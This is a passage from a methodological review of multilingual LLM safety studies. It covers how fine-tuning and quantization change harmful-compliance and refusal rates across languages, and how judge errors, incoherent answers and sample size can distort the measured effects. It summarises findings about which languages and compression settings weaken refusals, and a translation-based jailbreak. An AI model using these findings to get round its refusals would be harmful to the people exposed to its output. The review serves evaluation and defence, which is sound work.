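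The direction isn't fully universal either. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English. Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik barely changed the model's behavior in any language, and adding the English direction still left compliance above 40% in both. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) adds that refusal is shared across languages in some model architectures but not in others.

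### Harmless training, with effects of both signs

Hawkins and colleagues trained their models on harmless instructions instead, and their results are much less uniform. They tested each fine-tuned model in English and in the "local" language, meaning the one it had been trained in. The smallest models from their three families show how varied the effects were:

| Compliance with harmful requests | English prompts, before → after | Local prompts, before → after |
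|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained in Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained in Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained in Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained in Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

In the first row, training raised compliance by 41.8 points in English and 42.6 in Portuguese, so there is almost no interaction in percentage points. But the relative increase was much larger in Portuguese (a factor of 3.4, against 2.4 in English). In the second row, compliance rose by a factor of 2.5 in both languages, but by 46.6 points in English and only 25.4 in Hindi. The additive rule fits Portuguese and the multiplicative rule fits Hindi, although the model and the training recipe were the same, so nobody could have chosen the right null model by reasoning about Gemma alone.

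The choice of scale also affects the study's most quoted result, a fourfold rise in compliance. The rise occurred in one setting, the larger Gemma model (4 billion parameters) trained and tested in Portuguese. Compliance usually started lower in the local language than in English, and a low starting rate makes a large ratio easier to reach.

Llama's result in Hindi is different, because training raised compliance with English prompts by 16.0 points and lowered it with Hindi prompts by 9.3. These changes have opposite signs on any scale, which rules out training having pushed both languages in the same direction along a common curve. But they don't show why compliance fell in Hindi. The model may have become more cautious in Hindi, or it may have lost the ability to write useful answers in the language, harmful or not.

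Some of the evidence suggests that the models lost ability. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced the training strength to a quarter, Llama's compliance in Hindi rose slightly, to 25.3%, so the reversal depended on how hard they trained the model. After five passes through the data, compliance in many models fell to zero, which the team attributes to general collapse. The small Qwen model also answered fewer harmless requests. A fall in compliance can therefore be a sign of damage. The automated judge is another possible source of error, and *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how reliably such judges assess safety after multilingual fine-tuning.

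### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Most of the variation that Hawkins and colleagues found has no bearing on the idea of a shared mechanism, which is that the languages within one model depend on common weights. That idea doesn't imply that harmless training should change Gemma and Qwen in the same direction. Supplementary tests on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed the same difference between families, with compliance in English rising in Llama and compliance generally falling in Qwen.

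The relevant comparison is between languages within a single fine-tuned model, and the results are mixed. Training the small Gemma model in Portuguese had nearly equal effects in both languages, as shared weights would suggest. The larger Gemma model doesn't fit this pattern, because after training in most other languages it generally complied less with English prompts and much more with prompts in the training language. If both languages rely on the same weights for refusals, something else must have changed.

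The difference in training data could plausibly explain this. Poppi and colleagues' examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests, so the training worked directly against its refusals. Harmless examples contain nothing to refuse, so any effect on refusals is a by-product. Training on harmless Portuguese instructions might weaken refusals in general, and also make the model more fluent in Portuguese and so more able to give an answer that the judge counts as compliance. The effect of fluency would appear only in Portuguese. On this reading, the new results limit the shared-mechanism account to attacks aimed at refusals, where the evidence for it is strongest.

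The design can't settle the question because each model was tested only in English and the language it was trained in. The shared-mechanism account's strongest predictions are about third languages, such as how training in Portuguese should affect refusals in Hindi. Poppi and colleagues tested those combinations with harmful data, but Hawkins and colleagues left them out.

Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in each model's activations. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet often left compliance closest to its original level. Among the Llama models, smaller movements went with larger increases in compliance, but in the two 4-billion-parameter models from the other families, smaller movements went with more refusals. The team concludes that architectures differ in how they resolve the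 uncertainty that follows a small change.

That describes the pattern more than it explains it. A model that hasn't moved can't have changed its compliance, so the trend must reverse somewhere below the smallest movement the team measured. The more likely problem is that distance doesn't capture direction, since two models can move equally far, one toward refusing and the other away from it. Measuring how far each model moved along its own refusal direction would distinguish these cases, and the team already had the activations to do it.

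### Compression and the script gap

Quantization raises a similar question with a longer history. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues compressed a 103-billion-parameter Cohere model to 4 bits. Its scores on automatic tests fell by an average of 0.7% in languages written in the Latin alphabet and 1.9% in the others. When they used a finer method, with a separate rounding step for each small group of weights, the losses were 0.4% and 0.7%. The finer method removed most of the gap between the two groups of languages, as one would expect if the gap grows with the overall damage.

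These figures don't isolate the effect of script. The five Latin-script languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) are all Indo-European, and none of the other four (Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese) is. Most of those four also have less text on the web. Marchisio and colleagues compared each language's loss with the amount of text in mC4, a public web collection, because Cohere had not published its training data. The amount of text accounted for 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% with the plain 4-bit method.

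Italian and Japanese come close to a controlled comparison because they have almost the same amount of text in mC4, 162 and 164 gigabytes, but different scripts. With the plain 4-bit method, their losses were 1.2% and 1.4%, which suggests that the amount of data matters more than script. With the finer method, however, the 35-billion-parameter model lost 0.1% in Italian and 2.3% in Japanese. Two languages are too few to settle which factor matters more, particularly when the results change with the model.

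Human raters found no gap between scripts. On difficult prompts, the 4-bit model did about 16% worse than the original in both French and Japanese, and 4.6% worse in both Spanish and Korean. This is weak evidence, with only two languages in each group, but it suggests that the automatic tests and the raters were measuring different kinds of damage.

### Is English sample text to blame?

Many quantizers run a small sample of text through the model to determine which weights to round most carefully. Developers generally use English for this calibration, so the method may preserve the weights that matter most for English at the expense of other languages. This explanation is easier to test than ones based on a language's alphabet or its share of the training data, because the calibration text is easy to change.

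In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) changed only the language of the calibration sample, keeping its length fixed. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with GPTQ, average accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test was 48.9% after calibration with English, 50.5% with a mixture of languages and 44.3% with Swahili. With AWQ, the mixture reduced average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 14.88 to 14.64. Individual languages improved most under AWQ when the sample matched the language of the test. The choice of calibration language makes some difference, but the gains are modest.

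Calibration text can't be the sole cause either, because Marchisio and colleagues also found a gap in an 8-billion-parameter model that they had compressed with a method that uses none. That model lost 3.0% in Latin-script languages and 3.7% in the others.

### What targeted repairs found

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, tried to locate the damage and repair it. Thomas compressed two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits with GPTQ and English calibration. In the Qwen model, perplexity rose 1.35 times in English, 3.04 times in Japanese, 3.49 times in Korean and 4.37 times in Arabic. Accuracy on a four-option knowledge test gives a different impression:

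| Qwen2.5 3B | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original | 64.7% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy at 3 bits | 41.8% | 30.7% | 28.1% |
| Points lost | 22.9 | 21.4 | 21.9 |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 58% | 79% | 88% |

Quantization lowered the English score by slightly more points than the other two. But guessing scores 25%, and the Korean model started only 25 points above that and lost nearly all of them. (*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that some quantized models even score below chance in certain languages.) Whether quantization is worse for Korean than for English therefore depends on the measure, and anyone explaining the difference has to specify which measure they mean.

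For each language, Thomas trained a small correction that runs alongside the quantized weights and adds 0.12% to the model's size. The corrections closed 70% to 83% of the perplexity gap for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean across the two models. They closed much less of the accuracy gap, on average 28% in Qwen and 17% in Llama.

Thomas takes this as evidence that quantization error is specific to each language, but a comparison in the same paper suggests that most of the repairable error is shared across languages. A single correction trained on four languages recovered 64.6% of the perplexity gap in those languages, almost the same as the 65.4% recovered by separate corrections for each language. Separate corrections did better in Arabic (78.8% against 69.9%) but worse in French (38.2% against 54.0%).

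Two comparisons are also missing. Thomas trained no correction for English, so we can't tell whether English would have recovered just as well. Nobody applied the corrections to the unquantized models either. Further training on Arabic web text might improve any model's predictions of such text, in which case some of the recovery would have nothing to do with quantization.

Thomas compared every layer's output before and after quantization to find where the damage occurs. The largest errors were in layers 18 to 30 of Qwen's 36 layers and layers 7 to 14 of Llama's 28. Early errors pass through many later layers, which might explain why a correction could restore Llama's predictions of ordinary text without restoring its accuracy on harder questions.

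If this account is right, correcting the half of the model with the worst layers should work best. In Llama it did, at least for perplexity. Correcting only the first half recovered 43 points more of the perplexity gap than correcting only the second half, and 10 points more than correcting every layer. But correcting the first half recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 17% when Thomas corrected every layer. Correcting only layers 7 to 14 recovered 37% of the perplexity gap, compared with 45% for a correction spread over the whole model.

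The prediction failed in Qwen. Correcting the second half of the layers recovered slightly less of the gap than correcting the first half in both Japanese (68.2% against 70.2%) and Korean (70.5% against 73.1%). Thomas suggests that neither half contains all the worst layers, but layers 18 to 30 all lie in the second half of a 36-layer model. The figures may also be unstable, since correcting every layer recovered 71.2% of Qwen's gap in Chinese in the main results but 18.9% in this experiment.

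The worst layers differ between Qwen and Llama, which might explain why the repairs worked differently in the two models. But even if the account of depth is right, it doesn't explain why Arabic suffers more than English. For that, Thomas would need to show that repairing particular layers closes the gap between those languages.

### Training data, script and tokenization

Three explanations remain for the differences between languages: how much text in each language the model was trained on, which script the language uses, and how the model divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These factors are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. For example, a tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a sample of text, so it usually splits a language that is rare in that sample into more tokens.

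*The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose, in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects. The paper acknowledges that the amount of training data probably explains some of this. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* included both factors in an analysis of nine languages and could not determine which mattered more. Hindi fit the tokenization explanation poorly. In one of the two models tested, it needed about as many tokens per word as Amharic, but the model's ability to recognize harmful prompts deteriorated far less. Neither study tested quantization, but a study that did would have the same difficulty separating the two explanations.

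The most detailed explanation concerns the final layer, which contains one row of weights for each token. The model normally writes the token whose row gives the highest score. If rounding makes two rows identical, their tokens always tie, so neither can score highest alone. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, calls such tokens silenced. Pappalardo found that rounding the final layer of a small Qwen model to 8 bits silenced 550 of 2,550 Thai tokens but only 12 of 94,739 Latin-alphabet tokens.

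Pappalardo traced this to training. Rows for rare tokens change little during training, so they stay short and close together, and rounding merges them. Thai rows had a median length of 0.30, compared with 0.46 for the whole vocabulary. Rounding silenced none of the 4,149 Cyrillic tokens, so a non-Latin script alone does not cause the problem. Script, tokenization and training data are steps in one process here. The tokenizer gave Thai its own tokens, the model saw too little Thai to train many of them, and rounding then removed the small differences between their rows.

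But this well-supported mechanism doesn't explain the loss of accuracy that prompted the question. On a reading test, the model scored 32.1% in Thai before rounding and 35.3% after, and the change in accuracy didn't follow the number of silenced tokens in any of the ten languages. Some quantizers, including AWQ, avoid the problem by leaving the final layer at higher precision. Silencing could still matter when a model has to write Thai, which a multiple-choice test doesn't require.

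### Evidence that would supply a mechanism

For fine-tuning, a useful experiment would train one copy of a model on harmful data and another on harmless data, in the same language and with the same amount of training, then test both in several languages absent from the training data. The team would record each prompt's position along the refusal direction before and after training. If a common shift explains the results, the shift measured in English and the original scores in Hindi should predict the new refusal rate in Hindi, and adding back the lost amount should restore refusals in both languages. If Llama's compliance in Hindi fell because it could no longer write good Hindi, its answers to harmless requests should also have deteriorated, with little change along the refusal direction.

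For quantization, the easiest step would be to supply Thomas's missing comparisons by training a correction for English and applying all the corrections to unquantized models. Separating the effects of data, script and tokens would take more work. A team could train small models from scratch with the same tokenizer, vary only each language's share of the text, and quantize them all. To test script, it could train on a language written in two alphabets, such as Serbian, with equal amounts of text in each. If the damage depended on the share of text and not on the alphabet, differences in training data would explain the gap between scripts.

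The same measurements could help explain the result from Al Hakim and colleagues, in which 4-bit quantization reduced a Llama model's safe answers far more in Arabic than in English. Perhaps quantization lowers refusal scores equally in both languages, and more Arabic prompts were already close to the threshold. But the loss in Arabic was larger than the log-odds rule predicts, so either the Arabic scores are bunched more tightly around the threshold than that rule assumes, or quantization does extra damage in Arabic. Recording the scores of the same prompts before and after quantization would show which explanation is right.

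## Ruling out interactions created by the measurement

Before explaining why a model behaves differently in one cell, a researcher needs to confirm that it does. Every rate in a crossed evaluation comes from a judge or a program that reads the model's answers. If that judge or program makes more mistakes in one cell than in the others, the table can show a large interaction between two factors that have no effect on the model's behavior.

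### How a judge's errors become an interaction

Two figures describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate that a study reports:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In the following invented case, the model gives harmful answers to exactly 10% of requests in every cell.

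| Invented case | True rate | TPR | FPR | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, full precision | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Second language, full precision | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| English, 4-bit | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Second language, 4-bit | 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |

In every cell, 10 of every 100 answers are harmful and 90 are harmless. In each of the first three cells, the judge flags 9 harmful answers and 1.8 harmless ones, for a total of 10.8. In the last cell, it again flags 9 harmful answers but also 13.5 harmless ones, for a total of 22.5. The interaction is 22.5 − 10.8 − 10.8 + 10.8 = 11.7 points, and all of it comes from the judge. This could happen if the compressed model wrote garbled sentences in the second language and the judge flagged some of them. Running more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

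Judge error rates that are the same in every cell do less harm. They multiply an interaction measured in percentage points by TPR − FPR, so they cannot create one. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, that factor is 0.88, which shrinks a real interaction slightly. On a ratio scale, however, the same errors can create an interaction. Suppose the true rates are 1%, 4%, 4% and 16%, which fit the multiplicative rule exactly. This judge would report 2.9%, 5.5%, 5.5% and 16.1%. The multiplicative rule predicts 10.6% for the combined cell from the first three reported rates, so the reported rates show a synergy that the true rates don't.

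A judge that is less accurate in one language can also create a false interaction. Suppose quantization raises the true rate by 10 points in both languages, but the judge's TPR is 90% in English and 60% in the second language, with an FPR of 2% in both. The reported increases are then 8.8 and 5.8 points, which gives a false interaction of −3 points.

A judge that is equally accurate everywhere can still distort the comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly missed harmful answers on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges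 often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake the judges rarely made with other models.

A researcher who knows both rates for each cell can reverse the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the combined cell above, this gives (22.5 − 15)/(90 − 15) = 10%, and the interaction disappears. The correction needs error rates measured in that cell, because rates averaged over the whole grid would leave most of the false interaction in place.

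A cell that allows more attempts per request also collects more false positives, regardless of its other factors. Many attacks generate several answers to each request and count a success if the judge flags any of them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that, over 50 independent attempts, a judge with an FPR of 1% would report success on about 39.5% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

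### Judges that fail on particular combinations

The errors of real judges do vary with the combination. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models, used one automated judge to pick out answers that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The people rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to direct requests, one judge was right about 45% of those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge when Llama answered them, but considerably easier when Gemma did.

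These figures understate how well the judges would do on ordinary output, because people labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged. That leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge should recognize. But a study of attacks depends heavily on the difficult, flagged answers, and errors on them can change its conclusions. In one comparison, an attack that samples many slightly altered versions of a request had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed.

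*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports its judge's error rates, which few studies do. The judge missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its designers accepted many false alarms to miss fewer hazards, and they compare each system with a fixed reference so that errors common to both partly cancel.

These error rates can't apply everywhere. Under the formula, a judge with an FPR of 37.9% and a TPR of 83.6% would be expected to report at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe model. Yet the benchmark's average for attacked requests about sexual content, given earlier, was less than half that. The answers used to test the judge were probably harder to judge than most of the answers it later scored. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), researchers commonly validate each judge separately, on different data and in different settings,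 so error rates from one study are a poor guide to another.

### A Korean result checked by human readers

*Lost in Refusal* tests how much of a reported interaction remains when people read the answers. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They sent the original and fine-tuned models the same 291 harmful requests in each language and scored the answers with Qwen3Guard, an automated safety classifier. They fine-tuned with three random seeds because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

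The team preregistered three predictions before evaluating the main runs. The first was that the flagged rate would rise more in Korean than in English. This held for all three seeds, but the team already knew the result for one of them, so only the other two were a new test.

| Average share of answers flagged | English | Korean | Extra rise in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 6.9% → 7.8% | 5.2% → 17.9% | 11.8 points |
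| Harmless requests | 1.6% → 5.3% | 5.6% → 11.1% | 1.7 points |

The first row shows an interaction of 11.8 points between fine-tuning and language, with a 95% interval from 6.8 to 16.7. The team detected no change in English. To check the judge against people, they recruited three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three rated more answers as harmful after fine-tuning. For the seed they read, the judge's increase was 14.1 points and the readers' were 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, or about 40% to 75% as large.

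A fourth reader, one of the authors, marked 5 of the original model's answers and 11 of the fine-tuned model's answers unsafe on 145 prompts, an increase that was not statistically significant. The judge flagged 6 and 18 on the same prompts. Although the labels were hidden, this reader could often guess the model from the length of the answer.

The second row of the table provides another check on the judge. If the judge responded only to harm, fine-tuning on harmless data should barely change how often it flags answers to harmless requests. In Korean, that rate rose by 5.5 points. Subtracting this from the 12.7-point rise on harmful requests leaves 7.2 points, which is close to what the readers found.

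The same subtraction changes the interaction much less. Flags on harmless requests also rose in English, by 3.7 points, so the judge's apparent change in behavior was similar in both languages. Subtracting the 1.7-point difference between the languages leaves an interaction of about 10 points. The judge's scoring inflated the measured effect of fine-tuning in Korean, but this control gives little reason to think it produced the difference between Korean and English.

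The control is imperfect because its harmless requests were written to look dangerous. A model that refuses less will answer more of them, which gives the judge more text to flag, and nobody read those answers. The human evidence on English is also limited. Only two people read answers to 40 English prompts, and neither found a change.

#### Damage, cut-off answers and bad training data

Fine-tuning also lowered the model's average score on the task it was trained for, from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7, so general damage could have explained the Korean rise. The team first tested this by adding random changes to the weights, of the same size as those made by fine-tuning. The Korean rate hardly moved (+0.3 and −0.3 points in two trials). This rules out the size of the change as the cause, but the random changes didn't lower the task score either, so the test provides little evidence about damage.

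In a more informative test, they fine-tuned the model to summarize news articles. Its summaries improved on a standard measure of overlap with human ones, and the Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.5 points, with no increase in flags on harmless Korean requests. But the model's score on general tasks fell again, and part of the improvement in summaries came from learning to write one short sentence. The flagged rate can therefore rise while the model gets better at its trained task, although the team could not show that it rises without any loss of ability.

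They also applied a quarter of the original fine-tuning update. The Korean rate rose by 4.0 points, with no detected fall in the task score. But the interval for the rise included zero after they subtracted the change on harmless requests.

The limit on answer length could also have created an artefact. The team stopped every answer at 256 tokens, which in one run cut off 34% of the original model's Korean answers but only 8% of the fine-tuned model's. If the original model tended to reach harmful content late, the limit would have hidden that content. When the team regenerated the cut-off answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the Korean rise was 13.2 points instead of 12.7.

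The Korean training examples might also have caused the rise, because 7 of 30 had failed a quality check. But a model trained without any Korean examples showed about the same rise.

The internal measurements are more interesting now that these explanations are weaker. Fine-tuning moved Korean and English prompts almost equally far along the refusal direction. This fits the threshold account described earlier, since the original model already refused fewer harmful requests in Korean (59.8%) than in English (71.1%). The team doesn't claim to have shown a mechanism. Adding the direction back also made the model refuse a quarter of harmless requests.

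The result was less certain in a second model, Granite 4.1 3B. The judge's Korean rate rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but its flags on harmless Korean requests also rose by 13.1 points. Two readers found a significant rise in harmful answers, and two did not. The team calls the effect likely but not established.

### Broken answers that count as compliance

Many judges score a response mainly on whether the model refused. A damaged model may stop refusing because it can no longer write a coherent refusal, and its attack success rate will then rise even if its answers are useless.

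Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compressed a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and sent it 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests. At 4 bits, the share of requests that the judge counted as fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. They then checked the answers for repetition:

R = (number of three-word sequences − number of distinct ones) / number of three-word sequences

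An answer with 100 such sequences, 60 of them distinct, has R = 0.4. Agnihotri and colleagues marked an answer incoherent if R exceeded 0.3. The share of incoherent answers rose from 3.1% to 42%. When asked for an insult, for example, the 4-bit model kept repeating that it was not insinuating anything.

They did not report how many answers both fulfilled the request and were incoherent, but the totals imply a minimum. At 4 bits, the judge counted 349 answers as fulfilling the request and 101 as not, and 189 of the 450 were incoherent. Even if all 101 answers that did not fulfill the request were incoherent, at least 88 of those that did must have been incoherent too.

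| Of 450 requests | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled, according to the judge | 255 (56.7%) | 349 (77.6%) |
| Incoherent | 14 (3.1%) | 189 (42.0%) |
| Fulfilled and coherent | 241 to 255 | 160 to 261 |

The number of coherent harmful answers therefore rose by at most 20, or 4.4 points, and may have fallen by as many as 95. The reported increase was 21 points. These limits treat every repetitive answer as harmless, but some may still be harmful, because a model can give useful instructions and then start to repeat itself. The limits also don't account for forms of incoherence other than repetition.

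Among its coherent responses, the model complied 55% to 58% of the time at full precision and 61% to 100% of the time at 4 bits, so refusals may still have weakened. The compressed model might be more willing to help with a harmful request but less able to do so.

Other results also support general damage. At 4 bits, the model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, compliance rose only from 14.7% to 19.0%, and a test of instruction-following hardly changed. A researcher who crossed model size with quantization and measured only compliance would find a much larger effect in the smaller model, but would not learn that much of it could come from repetitive text.

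### Scores below chance

Benchmarks with fixed options have an equivalent problem, because a program has to find the chosen option in the model's answer. If the program can't find one, it marks the answer wrong even if the model can solve the question.

In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi tested four small models in eight languages before and after 4-bit quantization. One of the tests had ten options per question, so a model that always picked an option at random would score about 10%. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi. If its valid answers were at least as accurate as random guesses, at most about 36% of its answers were valid.

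The score of 3.6% came from the full-precision model, so quantization can't have caused it, though Soualhi attributes such scores to quantization collapsing the model's internal representations. Soualhi cites logs in which quantized models wrote something other than an option. The full-precision model scored 85% on a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning originally written in Hindi. It could evidently understand Hindi, and may have failed the first test because it didn't answer in the required format.

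This matters for the interactions Soualhi reports. Quantization lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's score in Swahili by 11.65 points on translated questions and by 1 point on native ones. Soualhi infers that quantization damages the connections a model uses to translate a question internally into English. But before quantization, the model had scored only 42.7% on the translated questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. The further fall to 31.1% might mean it produced even fewer valid answers.

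The largest loss in the ten-option test was in Russian, where the smaller Qwen model fell from 23.6% to 7.5% after quantization. Since 7.5% is below the 10% expected by chance, at least a quarter of the quantized model's answers were probably invalid. On the other test, its Russian score fell by 6 points with native questions and by 1 with translated ones. Reporting the share of valid answers in each cell, and the accuracy among them, would show how much of the loss came from format.

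Researchers can avoid invalid answers by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Agnihotri and colleagues did this for their multiple-choice tests, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost at most 5.1 points at 4-bit precision, although its written answers had deteriorated badly. Comparing probabilities measures the knowledge stored in a model better than scoring its written answers does, but it is less useful for predicting what users will receive.

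Software settings can also add errors. Soualhi found that one setting turned Gemma's reasoning mode back on in a study meant to run without it. Nikkumbh's team found a tool that counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, and another fault that did the same with unfinished reasoning. If such a fault affects only one model or one precision, it produces an interaction.

### Translation, floors and ceilings

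Translation can enter a study through the requests, through an attack that asks the model to work in another language, or through the answers, which Hawkins and colleagues translated back for an English-language judge. Nikkumbh's team checked 20 translated requests and found that the meaning had drifted in two, one in Korean and one in Chinese. If every model receives the same faulty request, the error mostly distorts the main effect of language. Translating the answers is riskier because the original and altered models may produce text of different quality.

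In *Lost in Refusal*, the share of Swahili answers that the judge flagged hardly changed after fine-tuning (+0.3 points). The team then machine-translated the Swahili answers that the judge had passed and had it score the English versions. The flagged rate was 17.9% for the original model and between 25.1% and 29.2% for the fine-tuned ones. The near-zero change became a rise of 7 to 11 points, which also changed the interaction between fine-tuning and language. Neither result is reliable, because nobody checked the translations and the judge's scores in Swahili had agreed poorly with the team's labels.

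*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the answers back. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a rule that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request into English.

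The 96% rate also leaves little room for a second factor to raise it further. If quantization made the model more compliant, the rate could rise by at most four percentage points under that attack, while it might rise by 30 for a plain English request. The resulting negative interaction would be removable in the sense described earlier, but it would mainly reflect the 100% limit on the rate.

Weak cells can look robust because their scores are already near the floor. Quantization lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 5.4 points in English but only 0.5 in Hindi, because its Hindi score was already 1.0%. A judge also creates a floor, because the rate it reports cannot, on average, fall below its false positive rate. Testing easier or harder requests in a pilot can help find ones that keep all four cells away from these limits in the main experiment.

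Researchers also have to decide what to do with invalid answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a judge's labels for the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Swahili, 129 answers were labeled unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% with the invalid answers included in the total and 59% without them. English had no invalid answers, so this choice changes the gap between the languages by 18 percentage points.

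### Checks to run in every cell

The easiest check is to run harmless controls. The researcher sends the same harmless requests through all four cells, with the same translation process and judge, and calculates the interaction in the rates of flagged answers. In the invented case at the start of this section, the controls would give rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 15%, an interaction of 13 points. Since 90% of the answers to harmful requests were also harmless, the expected false interaction is 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 points, which matches the reported interaction exactly. Real controls will be less exact, because a harmless answer to a dangerous request may look different from an answer about cooking.

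To check coherence, the researcher needs to count repetitive, invalid and cut-off answers in each cell and test the model's ordinary ability in the same language. The researcher can then report the rate of answers that are both harmful and coherent alongside the judge's original rate. A repetition formula is easy to run on every answer, but someone who reads the language should check a sample for fluent nonsense.

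Scoring the same answers with a second judge shows whether the interaction depends on the first judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the estimated standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the sources of variation before paying for the full evaluation.

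However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so agreement between judges does not prove accuracy. A second judge also has to work in the languages tested. Nikkumbh's team tried three alternative judges, and none reached 80% agreement with human labels in Korean. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, warns that judges often overestimate performance in languages with little training data and that many studies rely on only one judge.

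Human labels are therefore necessary, and they have to come from every cell. In *IndicSafe* (2026), for example, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers, 5% of the total, in a sample balanced across languages, models and types of harm. Smaller samples leave a lot of doubt. In *Lost in Refusal*, the judge agreed with 24 of 30 Korean labels, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

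The sample should include answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged, since flagged answers alone can't show how many harmful ones it missed. Human labels are most useful on requests where the judge's verdict changed between cells. *Lost in Refusal* had two readers review all 53 Korean requests on which the verdict differed between the original and fine-tuned models, plus 97 of the other 238, and weighted the results to represent all 291. For a 2×2 study, readers would need to see the answers from all four cells for each selected request, in random order and with the conditions hidden. The researcher can then calculate the interaction from the human labels and compare it with the one calculated from the judge's verdicts.

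## Choosing the cells and the sample size

Chance can make an interaction appear even if the judge never makes a mistake. When a researcher repeats an experiment with new harmful requests, or sends the same requests again, every rate comes out slightly different. An interaction combines four of these rates, so it includes the random error in all of them. It is also often smaller than the main effects, so a study large enough to measure those can be far too small to measure the interaction.

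### Where the factor of 16 comes from

The statistician Andrew Gelman quantified this problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. His derivation starts from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. Suppose a researcher divides N answers equally among the four cells of a 2×2 table, and outcomes within each cell have a standard deviation of σ.

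- A main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 answers each. Its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
- The interaction combines four averages of N/4 answers each. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, if a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. With half the size and twice the standard error, the interaction has a quarter of the main effect's ratio of effect to standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

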